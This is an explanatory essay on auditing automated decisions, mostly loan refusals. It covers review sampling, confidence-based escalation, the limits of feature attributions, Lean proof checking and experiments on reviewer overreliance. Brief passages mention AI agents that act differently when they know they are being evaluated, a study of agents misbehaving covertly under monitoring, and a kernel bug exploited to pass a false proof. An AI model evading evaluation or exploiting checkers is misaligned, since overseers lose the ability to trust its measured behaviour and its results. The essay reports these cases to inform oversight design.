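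False alarms have the opposite effect and inflate the apparent error rate. With the lender's better reviewers, a sample of 3,000 would produce about 18 correct objections and 59 mistaken ones, which suggests an error rate of 2.6% when the true rate is 1%. Someone therefore has to check the objections before the lender can use the figure. The 18 confirmed errors would then suggest a rate of 0.6%, which the lender would have to divide by 60%, the share of errors these reviewers catch, to get back to 1%. Without that correction, the lender could wrongly decide against full review, which costs more than it saves when the error rate is below about 0.75%.

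All these bounds assume that cases are independent. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier's template may share the same errors, and loan applications from one car dealer could too. If 3,000 applications came from 300 dealers, and the decisions on each dealer's applications were either all right or all wrong, the sample would count as only 300 independent cases, and the bound would be 1% instead of 0.1%.

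### Choosing which decisions to check

A simple random sample includes few cases from small groups. If 1% of applicants have thin files, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 30, and even a clean result would leave an upper bound of nearly 10% for that group. In stratified sampling, the lender divides the decisions into groups and sets a sample size for each. Checking 1,000 thin files and 2,000 others would lower the bound for thin files to 0.3%.

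The lender must then weight the results back to the real mix of cases, as Jarmak advises. Suppose reviewers find errors in 5% of the thin files and 1% of the others. The raw error rate in the sample is 2.3%, but the rate across all applicants is 1.04%.

Risk-based sampling goes further by concentrating on the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose the 50,000 decisions in which the lender's model is least confident contain half of the 10,000 errors, so one in ten is wrong. At a detection rate of 60%, reviewing them would yield a net gain of about $111 per decision, or $5.6 million a month. Reviewing the other 950,000 would lose about $2.5 million a month. Checking 5% of the decisions would produce nearly twice the net gain of checking all of them. Even at a detection rate of 14%, reviewing the uncertain decisions would gain about $19 per decision.

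*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that, to get as many decisions right as possible, a fixed review budget should go to the cases whose scores are closest to 0.5. But losses differ between loans. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) ranks cases by the expected saving from review, allowing for the reviewer's time and mistakes. With equally good reviewers, a loan with a 5% chance of a $20,000 loss should come before one with a 40% chance of a $500 loss. Returns diminish as the budget grows, because reviewers start with the cases where review helps most.

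Both rankings depend on a good risk score, and even a small error rate can create a lot of work. Jarmak calculates that a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions will raise 10,000 false alarms per million. If each took five minutes to review, the lender would spend over 800 hours a month on them. Still, Jarmak cites a 2025 study by Kale and colleagues of AI agents that misbehaved covertly. In that study, sending selected cases to people raised detection by about 15% compared with blanket oversight, at the same 1% false-alarm rate.

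Escalation misses the other half of the lender's errors, probably including the nurse's refusal, because they are among the confident decisions. The lender should therefore keep checking a random sample of confident decisions, even though each review costs more than it saves. Reviewing a sample of 5,000 would lose about $13,000. The sample would contain about 26 errors, and reviewers who catch 60% of errors would find about 16 of them.

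The lender would learn from the sample whether its confidence score still works. If the error rate among confident decisions rose to 2%, reviewers would recognise about 60 errors in the sample instead of 16. The lender could not reliably detect this rise from the escalated cases, because the score selected them.

The simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* gives some support for checking cases that the AI has not flagged. When the AI's chance of flagging a detectable error fell from 80% to 60%, 17 jurisdictions could meet their error target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 could if they also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases.

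### Turning the quantities into a deployment test

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, combine escalation and sampling in a test of whether an organisation can rely on an AI system with a given amount of human review. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. The reliability of the people and the AI together is

R = s·a + (1−s)·h

where s is the share of cases the organisation accepts without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

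The evaluators first run the AI on cases with known answers and record its confidence in each answer. They use half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold, below which cases go to a person. They pick the threshold that sends the fewest cases to a person while exceeding the target reliability by a set margin. They then apply that threshold, unchanged, to the other half and calculate a 95% lower bound on R. The system qualifies only if this lower bound reaches the target. If it fails, they may not adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases.

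Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They set a target of 76% and assumed that human reviewers would get 90% of cases right. The table shows four of the systems.

| System | Accuracy without review | Share sent to people | Estimated reliability | 95% lower bound | Lowest reviewer success that would still qualify |
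|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet needed about a quarter less review because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, and its estimate was just above the target, but the lower bound was below it. Better reviewers could not have raised the bound enough, because they would have seen only a tenth of the cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five distinct confidence values, and it met the target with the margin only when people reviewed every case.

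The main weakness is the 90% figure for human review, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed rather than measured. When they lowered it to 80%, the share of cases sent to people, averaged across all systems and a range of targets, rose from 53% to 76%. They also used the same figure at every threshold, although the cases an AI is least sure of may also be harder for people.

The last column of the table makes this weakness easier to deal with because it gives the accuracy reviewers need. To use GPT-5.4 at this threshold, a hospital would need reviewers who get at least 80.5% of the escalated cases right, and it could test them on cases with known answers. A requirement that can be tested this way is much more useful than a general promise that a human will be in the loop.

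The basic test counts all failures equally, so it can favour a different choice than a comparison of monetary gains would. On the lender's figures, reliability would be 99.0% with no review, 99.2% if people with a 60% detection rate reviewed the 50,000 decisions with the lowest confidence, and 97.6% if they reviewed everything. A reliability target of 99% would therefore rule out full review, even though full review gains $3 per decision. Chatrath and colleagues allow organisations to add a separate limit on serious losses.

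### What sampling cannot do

Reviewing a sample directly corrects only the errors in it. The lender's confident decisions include 5,000 errors, and reviewers who checked a random 5,000 cases would correct about 16 of them. They could help more people if those errors had a common cause. For example, after finding one merged credit file, staff could search the database for other files with two dates of birth, which might lead them to the nurse.

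A sample also doesn't give her a reason for the refusal. A low error rate is evidence about the system as a whole, and the decision about her could still be wrong. The lender could even cite the rate to her as a reason for not reviewing her case again.

The results also go out of date when the system changes. Suppose the lender checks 100 random decisions a day, and an update introduces a fault that affects 1% of decisions. At a detection rate of 60%, the lender would need five days to have a 95% chance of recognising even one of these errors, and by then the system would have made nearly 1,700 of them. Jarmak recommends extra samples aimed at whatever has changed. READY requires running the test again after a material change to the AI system or its working environment.

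Finally, a sample is informative only if the system treats sampled and unsampled decisions alike. Jarmak warns that an AI agent may adapt its behaviour if it knows it is being evaluated, and so removes from test prompts any words that suggest an evaluation. A lender can draw its sample after the decisions are final, so that nothing in an application reveals whether a person will check it. This isn't possible in tests before deployment, because every case is part of the test.

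## Theory: what a partial explanation can prove

Explanations, unlike samples, offer a refused applicant reasons. The two most common kinds have exact definitions, so we can work out what a reader can safely conclude from each.

### A rule about postcodes

Let f be the model, x an application and f(x) the decision. A counterfactual explanation is the nearest input x′ for which the decision changes:

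x′ = the z that minimises d(x, z), among all z with f(z) ≠ f(x)

Here d measures how far apart two applications are. The model doesn't determine whether $5,000 more income is a bigger change than another year in the same job, so someone has to choose d. Two lenders with the same model could therefore send an applicant different letters that are both true. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) considers three uses for counterfactual explanations: understanding a decision, contesting it and altering future ones.

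Feature attribution divides the output among the inputs. A popular tool called SHAP does this with the Shapley value, which game theorists devised for splitting a team's winnings. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep the applicant's values and the others take values from a baseline, such as past applicants. With two features, the share of feature 1 is

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

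The first bracket is the change in average output when feature 1 is added before feature 2, and the second is the change when it is added after. With more features, the formula averages this change over every order in which they could be added.

Suppose a model refuses anyone who earns less than $30,000 or lives in a listed postcode. Say 40% of applicants earn less than $30,000, 20% live in listed postcodes, and the two are independent. The model then refuses 52% of applicants. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0.

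One applicant earns 25 and lives outside the listed postcodes. The average output is 0.52 with neither feature fixed, 1 with only her income fixed, 0.4 with only her postcode fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Her income's share is ½(1 − 0.52) + ½(1 − 0.4) = 0.54, and her postcode's is ½(0.4 − 0.52) + ½(1 − 1) = −0.06. The shares add up to 0.48, the difference between her output of 1 (a refusal) and the average of 0.52. The table includes two other refused applicants.

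| Applicant | Share of income | Share of postcode | Nearest change that reverses the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 25, unlisted postcode | 0.54 | −0.06 | Earn 30 |
| Earns 50, listed postcode | −0.16 | 0.64 | Move to an unlisted postcode |
| Earns 25, listed postcode | 0.24 | 0.24 | Earn 30 and move |

The lender truthfully writes to the first applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of 30. If she really earns 34 and the lender has the wrong figure, she can send a payslip and get the loan. But she learns nothing about the postcode rule, because her letter would be the same if the rule did not exist. A true explanation of one decision can therefore help someone contest it without revealing a systematic fault.

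Other applicants' letters would reveal the rule. No increase in income would help the second applicant, so an honest counterfactual has to mention the postcode. In this population, 38% of refused applicants would get a letter that mentions postcodes, and the rest would get one about income alone. An auditor who read ten letters at random would find at least one that mentions postcodes more than 99% of the time. This works only if the lender reports whatever change would reverse the decision. If it limited its letters to financial changes, it would have nothing to tell the people it refused for their address.

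Attribution can do better, but whether it reveals the role of postcode depends on the baseline. The −0.06 shows that postcode plays some part. If the lender instead used a single reference applicant who earns 50 and lives in an unlisted postcode, the shares would be 1 for income and 0 for postcode. Both calculations follow the definition correctly, so a lender could hide the rule by choosing the second baseline. Even with the first, a letter that listed only the reasons for refusal would leave out postcode.

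### Several explanations for one output

The third row of the table could also mislead a reader. Income has a positive share of that refusal, but a higher income alone would not change the decision. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in medicine, where a model predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack. Feature attribution gives cholesterol the largest share, while the counterfactual explanation is that lower blood pressure and more exercise would change the prediction. A patient who sees only the attribution may think that lowering cholesterol would be enough, and one who sees only the counterfactual may think that cholesterol hardly matters.

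Xuan and colleagues propose giving people both explanations, but had not yet tested this on users. The pair would help the third applicant by showing her that both features count and that she must change both. It would not help the first applicant if the lender used the single reference applicant, because neither explanation would then mention her postcode.

A more basic problem is that one attribution can fit models that behave in opposite ways. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are "complete" and "linear". A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output over the baseline. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a linear method bases each feature's attribution on that feature's function alone. SHAP and another common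 method, Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone and gives one applicant 0.6 when the average score is 0.5. Completeness then requires income's attribution to be 0.1, the difference between the two. Near her income, the model's score could rise or fall as income increases, since the scores of people with very different incomes could keep the average at 0.5 in either case. Her attribution would be 0.1 either way, so she can't tell from it whether earning more would raise her score.

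The general theorem treats the reader of an attribution as someone testing one hypothesis about the model against another, such as "the score rises with income here" against "it falls". Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case over all the models that fit each hypothesis. For any test that uses only the attribution,

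specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A reader who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would do as well.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary over an interval around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline must lie outside that interval. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine a given behaviour near that value with almost any simple behaviour elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second assumption. Old-fashioned score cards do not, because they are linear, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The theorem also does not cover yes-or-no features such as "listed postcode", which have no nearby values.

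The worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing on both questions. Methods such as LIME, which examine only the model's behaviour near the example, could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

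*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when just one group of features is correlated, standard attributions fail for some very simple functions, but attributions to whole groups can succeed. A lender might therefore report one share for "existing commitments" instead of dividing it between total debt and monthly repayments.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. To find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, the lender can rerun her application at twenty nearby incomes and look at the results. This is less elegant than SHAP, but it answers the question. It requires access to the model, which an auditor may have but an applicant usually doesn't. Anyone with that access can also check a counterfactual explanation by running the changed application, so the theorem doesn't undermine explanations of that kind.

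### When an explanation makes an answer cheap to check

Attributions and counterfactuals describe how a model behaves, but a reviewer who must accept or reject a decision needs to know whether it is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a single decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer.

The main example is a maze. An AI system reports that there is a way through, and a person who gets no explanation must either solve the maze or trust the system. If the system highlights a path, the person can check the answer by following it. This helps even when the system is often wrong, because the person spots its mistakes quickly and solves only those mazes from scratch. In many other problems, too, finding a solution may take an enormous search, but checking a proposed one is fast.

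Fok and Weld argue that an incomplete explanation, such as a highlight covering 90% of the path through a maze, could still save enough work to be worthwhile. This depends on how easily the person can fill in the missing part. But a highlighted path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution. And if the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a path to the recommended exit is little help, because the person would still have to find routes to the other two to compare them.

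The same type of explanation can therefore work for one task and fail for another. A highlighted sentence in a trustworthy encyclopaedia can show where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review can't prove that the reviewer liked the film, because the reviewer may call it terrible in the next paragraph.

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, one of which was a lending task, the pair did not. In the last three, the pair did better with or without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld drew their theory from these studies and decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification. It would be more convincing if someone had sorted the explanations without knowing the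 results.

They also hold that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. If one program solved the maze and another drew the path, the drawing would not faithfully explain how the first program worked, but it would still prove that a path exists. This view is right for mazes, but it doesn't apply to the nurse's appeal because the appeal has to address the actual reason for her refusal.

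Lending has no equivalent of the highlighted path because, as Fok and Weld point out, one of two identical applications can end in repayment and the other in default. They would judge a reviewer on whether the reviewer relied on whichever could be expected to do better, the person or the AI, rather than on how each loan turned out.

Still, some of the facts behind a refusal are easy to verify. A reviewer can't check "Missed payments: 30%", but if the explanation is "Three missed payments on a card opened in 2009", they can open the card record and compare the holder's date of birth with the applicant's. In the nurse's case, this would take seconds and expose the merged file. A lender could probably make its explanations much more useful by citing records in them, even if it learned nothing new about its model.

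### Proofs that a small program can check

Mathematicians have taken this idea furthest. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the fundamental rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are so many steps. In Lean, the most popular system among mathematicians, an author writes both a theorem's statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks the proof. Anyone who trusts the kernel can accept the theorem without following the reasoning. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) presents this as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no mathematician can check every result personally.

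AI has made writing formal proofs much faster. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, but it has 13 million lines and nobody is going to read it.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an internal model, on 372 mathematical problems, and a day later it withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, notes that none of the three came with Lean code. About 45% of the 722 did. Lean is very good at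 catching such errors because its kernel rejects a proof that depends on a wrong sign.

But the kernel only checks that the proof establishes the statement in the code. People must check that this statement means what they intended. Xena gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which should state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The code refers to natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement, but they might miss one that made a theorem easier to prove.

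Code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but someone who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it proved the main result.

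Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it can still be a lot. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of symmetry. The Xena post reports that the file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups.

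Even a perfectly translated statement can be the wrong one. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question was whether the equations ever "blow up", meaning they allow infinitely fast flow. According to OpenAI, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the proof establishes statements "C" and "D" of the official prize problem. Statement C permits an external force on the fluid. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that most experts wanted to know what happens without a force, and that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without a contrived one. Lean could not have flagged this, because the official wording, from 2000, had always allowed the force.

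Verifying a result doesn't verify the explanation that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true theorem with a faulty proof that factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a correct proof, which passed Lean's check. Someone who saw only that the code passed could have taken it as confirmation of the faulty argument.

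Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes work. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is proved in a different way. They argue that the Lean code gives no assurance that the written proof is right, not that the proof is wrong. So if an AI system gives overseers a checkable result and a readable rationale, the check covers only the result.

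The checker can fail as well. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It exploited a bug to pass Lean's kernel, and it also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), de Moura, who created Lean, explains that his team released a fix within an hour of the report. He concludes that independent checkers still work, since passing both programs took two unrelated bugs, but that people must keep both up to date.

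In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) is more sceptical of independent checkers. He knows of no case in which one caught a false proof that had got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He compares storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first breaks down that the spare doesn't run. His point about the record up to then is fair, but a second checker also makes it harder to construct a false proof that will be accepted, and a list of caught errors doesn't show that benefit.

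Lean's developers responded by verifying a checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the compiler and other software it relies on. Breitner therefore also had AI translate the checker into another programming language, so that both versions can check a proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner says that mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He adds that he has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

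### Proving that the lender followed its own rule

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) showed how a lender can use two tools from cryptography to prove that it applied a fixed rule to an applicant's file while keeping the rule secret. The lender still can't prove that the applicant would default.

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. Before making any decisions, the lender combines its rule R with a random number r and publishes the scrambled result, C(R, r). Nobody can recover the rule from this value, and the lender can't later claim that it committed to a different rule. The lender commits to each applicant's data in a similar way.

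The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With each decision y on an application x, the lender supplies a proof that it knows some R and r such that they match the published commitment and R(x) = y. A simple program can check the proof. The applicant then knows that the lender used the rule it committed to, without seeing the rule or anyone else's data.

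This would stop a lender from inventing a rule afterwards or making exceptions for friends. It would not reveal the postcode rule, because the lender could prove that it applied that rule to everyone. Kroll and colleagues accept that a consistently applied rule can still be unfair. A regulator could inspect the committed rule in private, or the lender could prove that the rule never uses postcodes. Even then, the rule might use something closely related to postcodes, such as the branch where people applied.

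The proof also wouldn't detect wrong data. The lender could prove that it had applied its rule correctly to the nurse's merged file, even though that file included someone else's debts. If the lender had to open its commitment to her data, she could see exactly what data it had used.

### Readable models or proven reliability

One response to these limits is to use models that don't need separate explanations, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched a black box on every input would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If it is wrong about one person in ten, the people who receive it can't rely on it.

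Rudin also disputes that black boxes are more accurate on data with meaningful features, such as credit records. One of her examples is a short list of rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and number of past offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used. An auditor could find a postcode rule in a list like this by reading it.

The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding why it stabilises mood. Evidence that these treatments worked was enough to justify them. But theories about mechanisms have often led doctors to use treatments that proved useless or harmful. London concludes that demonstrated reliability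 at a specific task can be enough to justify using an AI system, and that patients may suffer if hospitals choose an explainable system over a more accurate one.

A well-known case counts against relying on accuracy alone. Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a model that learned from hospital records that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma patients had survived more often because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A test against past records would have confirmed the prediction, but a hospital that used it to send asthma patients home could have killed some of them. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the model's rule.

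London replies that the hospital should test a system on the task it will perform, which here is deciding whom to admit, rather than on predicting deaths among people who received the usual care. This is a good answer in principle, but it requires something like a clinical trial, and few organisations run one before they install software.

Lenders would also struggle to meet London's standard because they have no repayment records for the people they refused, so they can't show that those refusals were right. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay, though some would default. It would also have to measure more than accuracy, because a model with the postcode rule might predict defaults quite well and still be unfair. The unfairness would appear only when someone compared how the model treats reliable borrowers inside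 and outside the listed postcodes.

Rudin's remedy, a readable model, may not help a reviewer catch individual errors. Fok and Weld cite two studies in which people made no better decisions with readable models than with after-the-fact explanations of opaque ones. A readable model that used the nurse's merged file would also refuse her. Readable models are more useful for finding systematic faults, when an auditor has time to study the whole model.

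The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because London's argument applies only where the opaque model is more accurate. A lender can check this by building an opaque model and a readable one and comparing them on the same loans. If the readable model is about as accurate, there is little reason to accept the opaque one. For tasks such as interpreting scans, where the inputs are pixels instead of meaningful features, a readable model of equal accuracy is harder to build, so oversight has to rely more on evidence of reliability.

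## Experiments on people who receive explained recommendations

An explanation helps the lender's reviewers if it leads them to reject more wrong decisions without rejecting more right ones. Researchers usually test this by giving people recommendations from an AI system, some of them wrong, and choosing at random who also gets an explanation. They compare how often each group follows right and wrong advice. An explanation that improves judgement should widen the gap between the two rates, while one that only makes the advice more persuasive will raise both.

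Overall accuracy can hide the difference. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and a person working alone is right 70% of the time. Anything that makes the person agree with the AI more often, such as a more impressive logo, will move the accuracy of the final decisions closer to 90%, but the lender could get the same improvement by removing the reviewer.

### Agreement without better judgement

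Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by using an AI about as accurate as their participants. An equally accurate AI can still help a person if the two make different mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 4% of the time, so a person who always knew when to trust the AI could be right 96% of the time.

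On three datasets, teams of people and AI did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks. Working together tended to improve performance when people were more accurate than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was more accurate. Giving people explanations made no significant difference to how well the teams performed.

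This is a problem for a lender whose model is better than its underwriters, as in Jansen and colleagues' experiment on car loans. Letting reviewers overrule such a model on any application will probably make the decisions worse, unless the reviewers have information the model lacks.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely examine each explanation and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of its competence. Doctors have long countered similar habits with "cognitive forcing", which adds a step to the procedure to interrupt quick judgements, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis.

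In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of each. It was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

Some participants saw all this immediately. Others had to complete one of three forcing steps: answering before they saw the suggestion, waiting 30 seconds for it, or clicking a button to request it. The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

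| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake when the AI was wrong | n/a | 27% | 26% |

When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its advice and explanation did far worse than people who had no help. Forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. On the complete task, which also required choosing the best replacement, people followed the wrong advice 30% of the time with plain explanations and 26% with forcing, but the difference was not significant. No group saw the recommendations without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations themselves did any harm.

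Each time the AI made a mistake, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so that ingredient was missing from the list on the screen. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed, but most people didn't. A reviewer at the lender could similarly miss the nurse's merged file even when the evidence is visible.

Forcing hardly changed the score across all questions, which suggests that it also made people reject good advice. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with plain explanations and about 67% with forcing. So forcing raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the advice was right.

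That trade is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong often enough. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, forcing breaks even when the AI is wrong about 21% of the time. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a wrong override, as in the lender's example, the break-even rate falls to about 2.6%. The lender's model is wrong 1% of the time, so forcing its reviewers to think harder about every file would do more harm than good at these rates, even before counting their time. Forcing would make sense for the 50,000 least certain decisions, because one in ten of them is wrong.

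Staff may also resist the forcing designs, which participants rated as more complex than plain explanations. Participants who trusted the AI more and liked the system more did worse when the advice was wrong. A lender that chose its review screen based on its reviewers' preferences could easily pick the one that lets more errors through.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is closer to a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit of being right and accept the answer when checking isn't worth it. The early results had led some researchers to treat overreliance as a fixed weakness of human thinking.

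A simplified version of this account fits in one line. Let B be what a right answer is worth to the person, a the chance that the AI is right, T the cost of doing the task alone, and E the cost of checking the answer with the explanation. Someone who accepts the AI's answer without checking gets a·B on average. Someone who makes sure gets B, minus the cost of the effort. Making sure is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than (1 − a)·B, and an explanation changes what people do only if

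E < (1 − a)·B < T

If the task is easy, checking the AI's answer takes so little effort that people do it without an explanation. If the explanation takes as much effort to follow as the task itself, people still don't check. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations took this much effort. For example, reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

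They tested the account in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. The easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot tests. Some people also got an explanation, either a highlighted path through the maze or written directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

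The table shows how much overreliance fell in each comparison. The estimates are in the statistical model's units, not percentage points. If an interval includes zero, the data don't establish a difference.

| Comparison | Reduction in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation, easy mazes | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| The same, medium mazes | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
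| The same, hard mazes | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions, medium mazes | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| The same, hard mazes | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent, hard mazes | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

Highlighted paths clearly reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes, where finding the way alone took the most effort. They also made people's answers more accurate overall in those mazes, so people were not simply rejecting more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted an effect in medium mazes and did not find one. But the estimate for medium mazes lies between those for easy and hard mazes, and its interval is wide, so a modest effect remains quite possible.

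Written directions described the same path as the highlights, but people had to trace them through the maze word by word. The directions helped no more than a recommendation without an explanation. An explanation can therefore be complete and accurate without helping the person who has to check it.

The bonus study varied B, the size of the bonus. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a 50-cent bonus justifies up to 10 cents' worth of effort on a check, or about 30 seconds at the studies' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes. A 1-cent bonus justifies about half a second. People over-relied less when the bonus was larger, as the account predicts. In the final study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow, and on explanations for harder mazes.

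The lender's difficulty is that B is what the right answer is worth to the reviewer, and a clerk who lets a wrong refusal through loses nothing if nobody finds out. The lender could pay staff for each confirmed error they find. It would also need some penalty for false alarms, or reviewers would have a reason to object to everything.

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, by Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, appears to contradict the maze results. It reports an experiment in which explanations based on features reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. Both results can hold if the two kinds of explanation require different knowledge to check. People can follow a highlighted path about as easily in a large maze as in a small one, even if they couldn't solve the maze themselves. But to judge whether a model has given a feature the right weight, they must already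 know roughly what the answer should be, so checking gets harder as the decision does.

Loan decisions are probably more like Zhang and colleagues' task, because a reviewer can't trace a list of percentages back to the records behind it unless the lender also cites those records.

### Partial, full and missing explanations

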